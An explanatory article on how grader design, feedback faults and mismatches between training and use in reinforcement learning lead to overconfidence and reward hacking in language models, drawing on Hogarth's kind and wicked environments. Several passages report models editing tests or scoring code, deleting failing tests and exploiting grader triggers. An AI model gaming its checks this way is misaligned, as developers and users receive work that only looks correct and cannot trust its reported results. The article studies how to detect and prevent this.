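# How feedback in training environments shapes calibration and reward hacking in reinforcement learning

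## What reinforcement learning rewards and what calibration means

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training software changes the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. A large language model first learns to predict text from an enormous amount of writing, then learns to imitate good answers, and then goes through RL. This last stage gave chatbots much of their manner and gave the "reasoning" models that arrived at the end of 2024 much of their skill at mathematics and programming.

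In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from a numerical reward and doesn't have to be shown correct answers. Developers therefore have to express what they want through that number. The model can become overconfident, meaning surer of its answers than its record justifies, or it can learn to reward hack, meaning it finds a way to get the reward without doing the task. Developers would like to predict both problems, which raises the question of whether someone could tell what a trained model will get wrong by inspecting the feedback in its environment before training.

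### Policies, tasks and graders

Researchers call the model being trained a *policy*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a rule that takes the model's situation, called the state, and gives each available action a probability. Lambert's first example is a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on and turning it off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random. After many episodes it settles on a sensible rule, such as heating below 70°F and stopping above it. With a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is usually a whole answer, so the policy is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives every possible answer a probability.

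Reinforcement learning trains the policy on *tasks*. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at the start-ups and AI labs that build and use such tasks. They describe a task as a prompt together with a *grader*, which determines whether, or how far, an attempt met the objective. The grader's score is the *reward*. In one of their examples, the task is to fix a bug in a software repository, and the grader runs the test suite. In another, the model builds a pivot table in a clone of Excel, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. Barber and Denain acknowledge that people in the industry use "environment" loosely. The broad sense is the useful one for judging feedback, so here a *training environment* means a set of tasks, the tools the model may use, and the grader that scores the result.

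In each round of training, the software samples several answers to each prompt from the policy, and the grader scores them. An optimization algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, training used about 144,000 questions. The policy produced 64 answers per question, and the algorithm updated the policy once after each round of sampling.

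The next round samples from the updated policy, so a habit that scored well in one round, whether good or bad, appears more often in the next, where it can be reinforced again.

### Rewards from people and rewards from programs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases its reward on human preferences. Lambert describes three basic steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those preferences. Finally, they optimize the first model to score highly on the reward model. This method suits qualities that no simple program can check, such as the clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness of an explanation of opportunity cost.

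Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is for tasks where a program can check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report that introduced the name, keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a verification function. Lambert, who worked on the report, gives two examples. In the first, the model has to find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The program extracts the final number from the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77, and 0 otherwise. In the second, the model has to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The program runs the function on the inputs 0, 1 and 10 and gives a reward of 1 if all three results are right.

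Both checks are exact, but flawed work can pass them. An answer that left out 2 and 7 and counted 9 as a prime would also reach 77. A function that only returned three stored results would pass the three Fibonacci tests. RLVR removes the reward model's imperfect estimates of human preferences, but passing the check still doesn't guarantee correctness.

Sources differ on how much the gap matters. Lambert writes that most setups for tasks like these don't use a reward model because the models are robust to over-optimization there, meaning roughly that optimizing hard for the reward doesn't make the result worse. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". The disagreement is probably smaller than it sounds, because the environments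 differ. A coding agent with a file system, a command line and the repository's history has plenty of ways to exploit the reward, whereas a model that only has to give the answer to a sum has few.

### One update, worked through

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced an algorithm that has become a standard choice for RLVR, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). An algorithm has to separate good attempts from easy prompts, since a reward of 1 means little on a problem that the model always solves. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains an additional network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average reward of several attempts at the same prompt instead, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains as a sampled estimate of the same expected reward. Each attempt then gets an *advantage*:

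A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the rewards of the whole group. Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Take eight attempts at one task, of which one earns reward 1 and seven earn 0. The mean is 1/8, or 0.125. The standard deviation, in the version that divides by the size of the group, is the square root of 0.125 × 0.875, or about 0.33. The successful attempt therefore gets 0.875 / 0.33, about +2.65, and each of the others gets −0.125 / 0.33, about −0.38. The same arithmetic for other groups of eight gives:

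| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

Training reinforces rare successes most strongly. In a group of 64 attempts, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, a single success has an advantage of about +7.9. The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same score, so several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3% of the time.

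Some object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, which would leave +0.875 for the success and −0.125 for each failure when one attempt in eight succeeds. Lambert points out that dropping it also reduces the weight on prompts with one success among many failures, which may be the hard cases from which the model has most to learn.

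Now suppose the task was to fix a bug, and the one successful attempt out of eight deleted the failing test. Its advantage is still +2.65, because the formula uses only the eight rewards, not how the attempts earned them. The content of an attempt determines which behavior the update affects, but the rewards alone determine whether the advantage makes that behavior more or less probable, and how strongly.

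In the basic version of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) receives the advantage of the whole answer, so a wrong step in a correct answer gets the same credit as the sound ones. *DeepSeekMath* also explored having a reward model score each step of the reasoning, though this brings back a learned grader that can make mistakes. Most recipes also penalize the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself. This penalty limits how far the policy moves, whether the model is learning to fix the code or to delete a test.

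### Calibration

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence in each answer. If about 80 of the answers are right, the model is well calibrated on those questions. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident. The model may state its confidence, or researchers may infer it from the probabilities the model assigns to its output.

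Calibration is separate from skill. A weak model that gets 30 of 100 answers right and gives each one 30% confidence is perfectly calibrated. A stronger model that gets 90 right but claims to be certain of all 100 is overconfident, and its ten errors may do more harm because users have no warning of them.

The pass-or-fail rewards of RLVR ignore confidence. An answer of 77 to the sum of primes earns 1 whether the model adds that it is certain or that it is guessing, and a wrong answer earns 0 either way. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with GRPO on mathematics problems and tracked its confidence on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy also improved, but their measure of excess confidence still grew. This is the direction one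 would worry about with a reward that ignores confidence, but the result comes from one model on one short exam, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others.

### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

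Language models do the equivalent with code. A late 2025 page from NIST, the US standards institute, lists cases that evaluators caught. Some models modified the tests or the scoring code. Others, working on a benchmark of bug fixes, searched the repository's history and found information about later versions of the code. NIST counts a case as cheating if it goes against the evaluator's intent, even if the prompt contained no rule against it. The same standard makes sense for training, since the boat in CoastRunners broke no rule of the game either.

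The simplest explanation for reward hacking, given in the forum essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, is that RL trains models to take actions that get high reward, and hacking is sometimes a good way to get it. The essay also suggests that RL can encourage hacking less directly, by teaching a model to persist, look for creative solutions and try long shots when nothing better is left. These traits help a model find loopholes as well as do honest work.

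### Three faults in feedback

If updates depend only on the rewards, and not on how attempts earned them, the feedback should be a good predictor of what a model will get wrong. The psychologist Robin Hogarth, quoted in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (Didau, 2015), took a similar view of human intuition. He called settings with accurate and reliable feedback "kind" and those where feedback is absent or biased "wicked". In a training environment, there are three faults to look for in the feedback.

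- *Misleading feedback* is reward that systematically favours outputs the designers do not want, as the points in CoastRunners did.
- *Selective feedback* covers only some actions, or reflects only part of what happened, as when a grader tries a function on three inputs and ignores all the rest.
- *Delayed feedback* comes long after the action, or gives way to an early stand-in for the real outcome, as when a rater scores a piece of financial advice on the day, years before anyone knows how the investment did.

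Only attempts that the policy actually makes receive an advantage, so a policy that never hits a loophole in the grader will not learn to use it, however badly the developers wrote the grader. If the policy hits the loophole in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts will include at least one hit about 8% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47% of the time. Two models can therefore learn different things from the same environment, and predicting the result requires knowing something about what the model is likely to try as well as what the grader rewards.

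## Comparing the training setting with the setting of use

A learner that gets prompt, accurate feedback on everything it does can still be unprepared if it practised on different problems from the ones it meets later. An audit of a training environment should therefore start by comparing it with the setting where people will use the model. Psychologists developed a framework for this kind of comparison to explain when people can trust their intuition.

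Hogarth, in *Educar la intuición* (2003), compares a meteorologist with a physician in a busy emergency room. The meteorologist knows how weather systems develop, has up-to-date information, and soon finds out whether each forecast was right. The physician also knows a great deal but has to decide quickly, and mostly sees only how patients respond in the short term, because some go home and never return and others move to different departments. A forecast also has no effect on the weather, so it can't change the feedback the meteorologist gets. A diagnosis can change the physician's feedback because it leads to treatment, which affects how the patient responds.

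Most jobs probably fall in between. Hogarth sent text messages to 24 executives at random moments, four or five times a day for four to ten working days, and asked about the last decision each had made. They had received or expected feedback on about 65% of their decisions, and much of that feedback wasn't informative.

Hogarth illustrates a wicked environment with a story from the medical author Lewis Thomas. In the early 20th century, a physician in a New York hospital became known for diagnosing typhoid fever in its early stages. He believed that the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt patients' tongues before making his predictions. His predictions always came true, because he didn't wash his hands and was spreading the typhoid himself.

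This physician would have passed a calibration check, because he confidently predicted typhoid and his patients then developed it. Checking more of his predictions against the same patients would only have made him look better. To find the error, someone would have had to look at similar patients he hadn't touched.

### The learning setting and the target setting

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, turned these examples into a general scheme. People learn in a learning setting and use what they learned in a target setting. The environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches closely, and wicked if it doesn't. In their running example, a personnel manager learns from past applicants how well a test predicts job performance, then uses the test to choose among new applicants.

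They distinguish six cases. The hiring examples in the table are theirs, and the last column gives a roughly similar situation in RL.

| Case | How the settings relate | Hiring example | Similar situation in RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (kind) | They match exactly | Test scores predict performance perfectly | A model trains on multiplication with an exact checker, and users ask for the same kind of multiplication |
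| B (kind) | They match apart from random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly | A test suite occasionally fails good code at random |
| C (wicked) | The learning setting lacks part of the target setting | The firm never hires low scorers, so the manager never sees how they would have done | Every training task has a solution, but some of the users' tasks don't |
| D (wicked) | The target setting is only part of the learning setting | The best candidates stop applying, and the manager doesn't notice | Training mixes easy and hard tasks, but users bring only hard ones |
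| E (wicked) | They overlap, and something systematic distorts the overlap | The people hired get excellent mentors, which raises their performance | A coding agent can edit the tests that grade it |
| F (wicked) | They have nothing in common | The manager goes by physical appearance, which has nothing to do with performance | The reward depends only on an answer's length, and users need correct answers |

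The typhoid physician belongs under case E, which includes self-fulfilling prophecies. So does the coding agent, whose edits to the tests make its work look correct.

A wicked environment isn't always harder to predict. Hogarth and colleagues point out that people can predict worse in a very noisy case B than in a mild case C. The noise in case B tends to average out over a larger sample, while the systematic mismatch in case C may not. Suppose a flaky test suite fails good code one time in ten and always fails bad code. Good code still gets more reward on average, so over many updates the policy should learn to write it. But if an agent can edit its tests, more training gives it more practice at editing them.

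An environment that changes over time can also be kind. Someone who has lived through several winters can prepare for the next one because they have had the chance to learn the seasonal cycle. Similarly, varied training tasks could be a kind environment for a model whose users will bring varied tasks.

The 2015 scheme shifted the emphasis of Hogarth's idea from the quality of feedback to the match between the settings of learning and use. Feedback can be good even when the settings don't match. Hogarth's 2003 essay describes people who move abroad and find that the social norms they absorbed at home no longer work. The feedback they grew up with was accurate, but it was about a different place. Similarly, a training environment with a flawless grader can still differ from the setting where the model is used.

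### When experience deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgments go wrong, while Gary Klein had studied people whose intuitions work, such as the commanders of firefighting companies. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two necessary conditions for skilled intuition.

The first condition is a high-validity environment, where identifiable cues have stable relationships to later events or to the outcomes of possible actions. The second is an adequate opportunity to learn those relationships through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. A fire commander's sense that a building is about to collapse can meet both conditions. A trader's feeling about a stock fails the first, because any public information that predicted the price would already have moved it. Validity doesn't require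 certainty. Skill improves poker players' bets even though good players still lose plenty of hands.

Kahneman and Klein warn against using a person's confidence as evidence that either condition holds. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. People can therefore stay overconfident even when they get accurate feedback, so faulty feedback can't be the only cause of overconfidence.

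They also observe that professionals tend to be skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which they call *fractionated expertise*. Auditors may handle accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly. Weather forecasters predict rain and temperature better than hail. Financial analysts may judge a company's prospects well without being able to tell whether its stock is underpriced. It's hard for the professionals, and for anyone watching them, to recognize the limits of their skill.

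According to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, people who study expertise have largely agreed since the 1990s that it exists but emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

An RL policy seldom lacks practice. One pass through *DeepSeekMath*'s training questions would give the policy more than nine million graded attempts. It is less certain that the grader responds to the right things and that the practice covers what users will ask for. Fractionated expertise also seems likely. A model that is very reliable at competition mathematics may sound equally sure about a business forecast, and the user can't easily tell that training covered only the mathematics.

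### Forecasters and physicians

The standard comparison for how feedback affects calibration is between weather forecasters and physicians. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, described results from working forecast programs and experiments in the United States. They concluded that forecasters could give reliable (that is, calibrated) probabilities for rain and for maximum and minimum temperatures.

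A forecaster can be well calibrated but poor at discrimination, the ability to separate rainy occasions from dry ones. In a town where it rains on 20% of days, a forecaster who says "20%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* examined samples of the National Weather Service's rain forecasts and found them relatively well calibrated and unbiased but somewhat lacking in discrimination.

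Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981, reprinted 2009), studied doctors at an outpatient clinic while they treated patients who might have pneumonia. The doctors overestimated the probability of pneumonia, though they apparently weighed the evidence reasonably well. They responded sensibly to how informative the presence or absence of each symptom was, and they seemed to use base rates (how common the disease was among such patients) correctly.

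In a companion paper, *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic*, Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski (1981) concluded that incomplete feedback might sustain doctors' inefficient habits of ordering chest x-rays, because the feedback depended on their imperfect decisions about whom to x-ray. This fits Hogarth's account, but feedback isn't the only difference between the professions.

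Missing a case of pneumonia usually does more harm than ordering an unnecessary x-ray, so a doctor who puts the probability too high may just be expressing caution. Forecasters also have far more practice at stating probabilities. The National Weather Service has issued rain probabilities nationwide since 1965, while doctors can usually treat a patient without stating a probability. Forecasters are also given guidance forecasts. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reports three experiments in four Weather Service offices, including one on how this guidance affects rain probabilities. A shortage of useful medical cues seems a weaker explanation for the difference between doctors and forecasters, since Kahneman and Klein count medicine as a fairly high-validity environment.

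Comparing two judgments within one profession removes some of these differences. In one study, 56 pediatricians at different stages of training estimated the chance of a positive result for 392 chest x-rays and 595 throat cultures. Their x-ray estimates improved with training, both in calibration and in separating positive cases from negative ones, but their throat culture estimates showed no regular improvement. Base rates probably don't explain the difference, since 28.6% of the x-rays and 32.9% of the cultures were positive. X-ray results may come back faster, or a sore throat may offer fewer useful clues.

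This evidence doesn't come from a controlled test, because nobody assigned people at random to kind and wicked jobs. Hogarth and colleagues describe an experiment by Hogarth and Soyer that comes closer, because the researchers created the kind environment themselves. They gave participants probability problems that people usually get wrong and let them watch simulated outcomes one after another. The participants then made quite accurate judgments and were confident in them. A better learning setting seems to improve judgment, at least for problems of this type.

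### Questions to ask of a training environment

Applied to RL, the scheme suggests several questions for an auditor.

- Do the tasks resemble what users will ask for? Bug fixes that all come with a clear description and a complete test suite leave out vague requests, and also requests from users who are wrong about where the bug is.
- Do the tools behave the same way? A model that learned spreadsheets in a clone of Excel may never have met a locked file, a missing permission or a feature that the clone lacks.
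- Would users accept what the grader accepts? A grader that runs a function on three inputs passes code that a user will soon run on a fourth.
- Is the share of solvable tasks about the same?
- Can the model change the evidence that the grader sees? If it can, its success rate in training may say as little as the physician's record did.

Training tasks and users' tasks can differ in whether they are solvable. This difference is easy to overlook, and efficient training can widen it. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails, so some developers prefer tasks that the model can already sometimes solve. This makes sense for teaching the model to solve tasks, but it filters out those where the best response would be "I can't do this" or "this can't be done", and users will bring some of those.

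The same model can be calibrated on its training questions and overconfident on users' questions. Suppose a model gives every answer with 90% confidence and gets 90% of solvable questions right. If all the training questions are solvable, the model is perfectly calibrated on them. If 30% of users' questions have no correct answer and the model answers them anyway with the same confidence, its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, so it is overconfident by 27 percentage points.

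Case D can produce a similar gap. Suppose a model gets 95% right on the easy half of its training tasks and 55% right on the hard half. If it always reports 75% confidence, it looks perfectly calibrated on the mixture, but it is overconfident by 20 points when users bring only hard tasks. If it instead reported 95% on easy tasks and 55% on hard ones, it would stay calibrated after the same change. A mismatch in the mix of tasks can therefore harm calibration when the model can't tell the kinds of task apart, which is a good reason to check calibration separately for each kind.

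Developers can test some of this by keeping part of their material out of training. *RLVE* (2025) introduced a suite of 400 environments whose answers a program can verify, with 50 of them held out for testing. The researchers built training collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, each containing all the smaller ones. The smallest has only multiplication, the next adds division, sorting and a mathematical game, and the larger ones include problems such as finding the shortest path through a network. The researchers can then compare how models trained on more or less varied material perform in environments that none of them trained on.

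Held-out environments are a stronger test than new questions from familiar environments. Still, they come from the same suite as the familiar ones, and all have automatic checkers. A good result would be evidence that skill carries over from one kind of checkable problem to another, but much weaker evidence that it carries over to a request for advice or a messy task in a company's own software.

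### Where the comparison with people breaks down

No published study appears to have sorted RL environments into Hogarth's cases and then measured the errors of the language models trained in them, so the link between his taxonomy and RL-trained models is still an inference. The closest work, *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* (2025), applies his terms to agents built on language models. It argues that these models do well in kind environments because they match patterns, and that they have no way to handle wicked ones. In one of its examples, a user leaves in the middle of a task, and the model can't tell whether the user is dissatisfied, distracted or undecided. The argument is conceptual and doesn't include a comparison of RL training environments. The paper also describes kind and wicked as ends of a continuum, which fits poorly with its claim that the models have no way to handle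 wicked environments.

The inference looks fairly safe for some of the errors on Hogarth and colleagues' list, such as the "hot stove" effect, in which people who have a bad first experience with something avoid it and so never find out whether they were just unlucky. For example, a manager might drop a new process after a poor start. A policy can make a similar error. Low scores make an action less likely, so later rounds of training sample it less often and collect less evidence that could reveal the early scores as unrepresentative.

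Reward hacking is harder to fit into this comparison. The manager in the hiring example learns from job performance, which is what the firm cares about, but in RL the reward may differ from what the developers want even if the two settings are identical. The boat in CoastRunners could have trained and raced on the same course and still gone round in circles collecting points. This would look like case A to an auditor who compared only the courses. To catch the problem, the auditor has to count the grader as part of the learning setting, and the developers' or users' own judgment of the result as part of the target setting.

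The forecasters' good calibration also may not carry over to models. A forecaster states a probability that can be checked against the weather, but a pass-or-fail reward checks only the answer. An environment can therefore be kind with respect to answers while giving no feedback on confidence. Fast and accurate grading is not a reason to expect a well-calibrated model unless the grading also covers confidence.

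The most fundamental difference is that people form beliefs about why they got the feedback they did, while a policy update does not. These beliefs can keep people from learning the wrong lesson from a success if they realize it was luck, but can also keep them from learning from good feedback, as happened with Kahneman and the officer candidates. A language model may well write reasoning about its grader during an attempt, but the update treats that reasoning like the rest of the text and reinforces it if the attempt scored well.

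The typhoid case shows why this matters for fixing the problem. If a colleague had explained to the physician how the disease spread, he would presumably have been horrified and started washing his hands. If a policy took his place and received a reward of 1 for every correct prediction of typhoid, washing its hands would make fewer of its predictions come true, so training would favor leaving them dirty. Teaching the policy how typhoid spreads might even help it score higher. The developers would have to change the reward or stop the policy from touching patients before the outcome is known.

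## Checking for graders that reward the wrong answers

A grader can reward the wrong thing even if the training tasks closely match what users will ask for. Every practical grader makes some mistakes, so an auditor can't reject a grader just because it has passed a wrong answer. It matters more whether the policy can learn to cause the mistakes.

### Random error and exploits

Suppose a grader passes wrong answers at rate a and fails right answers at rate b, and that these rates are the same for every kind of answer. A policy that is correct with probability p gets a reward for a right answer with probability p(1 − b) and for a wrong one with probability (1 − p)a. Adding these gives:

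expected reward = a + (1 − a − b)p

Suppose a grader rewards a fraction a = 0.05 of wrong answers and fails to reward a fraction b = 0.10 of right ones. A policy that is right with probability p then has an expected reward of 0.05 + 0.85p, which is 0.22 for a policy that is right 20% of the time and 0.73 for one that is right 80% of the time. The errors shrink the difference between them from 0.60 to 0.51, but the better policy still earns more on average, as it does whenever a + b is below 1. If the sum is exactly 1, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if it is above 1, worse policies earn more.

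In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how grading errors affect GRPO. On average, a right answer's advantage exceeds a wrong answer's by (1 − a − b)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In their model, random error with a + b below 1 slows learning but doesn't change the final outcome. When they added artificial grading errors while training a small model on Python tasks, its accuracy rose or fell as the formula predicted.

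Other experiments fit the formula less well. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grading errors. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, after researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% without the flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped only 30%, although the formula predicts at worst slow learning at that level.

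Suppose the policy has an exploit that passes 60% of the time, whether or not it has done the task. With the same a and b, honest work earns more only if 0.05 + 0.85p is greater than 0.60, which requires p to be above about 0.65. On a task the policy solves 90% of the time, honest work earns 0.815, more than the exploit. On one it solves only 10% of the time, honest work earns 0.135, less than a quarter of what the exploit earns. On an impossible task, the exploit earns twelve times as much as honest work. The policy therefore learns exploits first on hard and impossible tasks. Gupta and Joshi similarly report that, for policies that could overwrite their own evaluator, hacking succeeded most readily when legitimate reward was scarce.

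A grader that fails correct work also makes exploits more attractive, because it lowers the reward that honest work can earn. The table applies the same hypothetical 60% exploit to error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected for real graders.

| Grader | a | b | 1 − a − b | Exploit wins if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 5% | 10% | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 0.67 |
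| Language model as grader on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on other data | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 0.99 |

AceMath-7B-RM rarely passes a wrong answer, but it rejects so much correct work that the exploit would beat almost any honest policy. The language model has the lowest threshold, but only because it already passes a third of honest wrong answers. Language models can also be easy to fool. In one study, Llama-3-70B's false-pass rate averaged 80.6% on answers that were just a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, compared with 6.0% for GPT-o1.

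Real grading errors are spread less evenly than the formula assumes. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between grading errors on attempts at the same prompt, although differences in prompt difficulty may explain part of it. If a checker can't read a certain form of answer, it may mark all eight attempts in a group wrong, and then the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

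### Errors that a policy can aim for

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately built consistent errors into a grader for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The faulty grader supplied the reward, while an exact checker could track the policy's true accuracy.

Graders that consistently marked right answers wrong mostly just delayed learning. In the most extreme test, the grader rejected every answer in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3-7B learned to repeat English words, which confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

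Passing wrong answers did more damage. When the grader passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy learned to start with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but its accuracy leveled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under an exact grader. When the trigger word was "python", the policy wrote what looked like Python code followed by a made-up output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

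To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues averaged the advantages that an exact grader would have given to all the attempts containing a trigger. If the average is positive, the trigger tends to appear in good attempts. Rewarding it usually leads to a plateau, because soon nearly every attempt passes, leaving no differences within groups to learn from. If the average is negative and the trigger is common from the start, the policy learns the bad habit that comes with it and training collapses. Rare triggers with a negative average tended to die out.

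The grader's error rate before training predicted these outcomes poorly. In another test, accuracy leveled off when the grader accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer. When the grader accepted near misses on only one side, it made fewer errors at the start, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided reward systematically pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

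But a consistent error doesn't always do damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on 250 Python tasks. One set of runs used the original tests to compute the reward, about three per task. The other used about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and about 48% of the programs they wrongly rewarded had real bugs. Yet the two versions of the model differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks. The share of wrongly rewarded programs was also about as high in the first training steps as later.

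A likely reason is that these errors had little in common. The word "python" made the arithmetic grader accept wrong answers on every question, but a buggy program that happens to pass three tests for one task doesn't help with the next task. The policy had no general trick to learn, at least in 400 steps with a model this small.

Zhang also tested a way to find weak tests before training that takes little compute. It samples 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counts how many pass the original tests but fail the larger set. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with where training later rewarded wrong programs. The method only finds mistakes the model already makes, so auditors should also search for inputs that fool the grader. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) found that simple search could exploit realistic bugs, such as a checker that accepts the first number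 in a response. A policy that gives its guess first and its real answer later would get full marks from such a checker whenever the guess was right.

### Hackable rewards

A grader with uniform error and a + b below 1 is a safe substitute for a perfect grader because both put policies in the same order. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when other substitutes are safe. Write V₁(π) and V₂(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under two different reward functions. The two are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

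V₁(π) < V₁(π′) and V₂(π) > V₂(π′)

In other words, some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other.

Their main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means some policy together with every small adjustment to its probabilities. On such a set, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. The set of all policies and the set of all nearly optimal policies both qualify.

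Their example of a cleaning robot helps show why the theorem is so strict. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the reward counts only the attic and bedroom. If the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms, the omission is harmless, because no change of list both raises the reward and lowers the value to the owner. The omission can do harm if the robot can also act at random. Switching from a policy that always cleans the attic and kitchen to one that cleans the attic and bedroom with probability 0.6 each, and never the kitchen, raises the expected reward from 1 to 1.2 but lowers the expected value to the owner from 2 to 1.2.

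Language models also choose their answers at random, so almost any grader whose errors are not uniform will be hackable in this sense. But Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking. Their definition counts any pair of policies in the set, including ones that training is very unlikely to reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition for unhackability "clearly too restrictive" and instead uses a definition based on the correlation between the two rewards. The theorem gives auditors good reason to stop looking for a grader that no policy could exploit and to ask which exploits the policy being trained is likely to find.

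### From the boat race to reward models

In the CoastRunners case of 2016, OpenAI reported that circling in the lagoon scored more than completing the course normally could, so an agent could not have outscored the exploit by racing better. DeepMind (2020) described the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward, which is a reward for intermediate steps meant to make the real goal easier to learn. These points changed which policy was best, as shaping rewards can.

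OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles. RLHF later used human feedback to train language models, but usually through a reward model, which a policy can also exploit.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of the people. It compared pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. They then optimized policies for the smaller models' scores and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the smaller models' scores went on climbing. For RL, the gold score followed

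R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they started. α sets the early gain, and β sets the later loss. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so with a smaller β the policy can move further before the curve starts to fall.

Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall in the gold score. If a reward model's score were the gold score plus such noise, the gold score would rise less than the reward model's score during optimization, but it would keep rising. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that the noise must have a different form or that something else was also going wrong.

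*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same problem, following the same curve, in training methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how far a policy can safely move given the amount of preference data. They found that the true gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. By this rule, more preference data makes a reward model safer to optimize, but slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the safe K but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

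### How misleading feedback produces overconfidence

Unlike pass-or-fail checks, reward models often give higher scores to answers that sound confident, whether or not those answers are right.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached confidence scores to answers from a benchmark for reward models, using 7 to 10 for high confidence and 0 to 3 for low. Given two copies of the same answer that differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with high confidence, even when the answer was bad. RLHF with an ordinary reward model generally improved accuracy but increased the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

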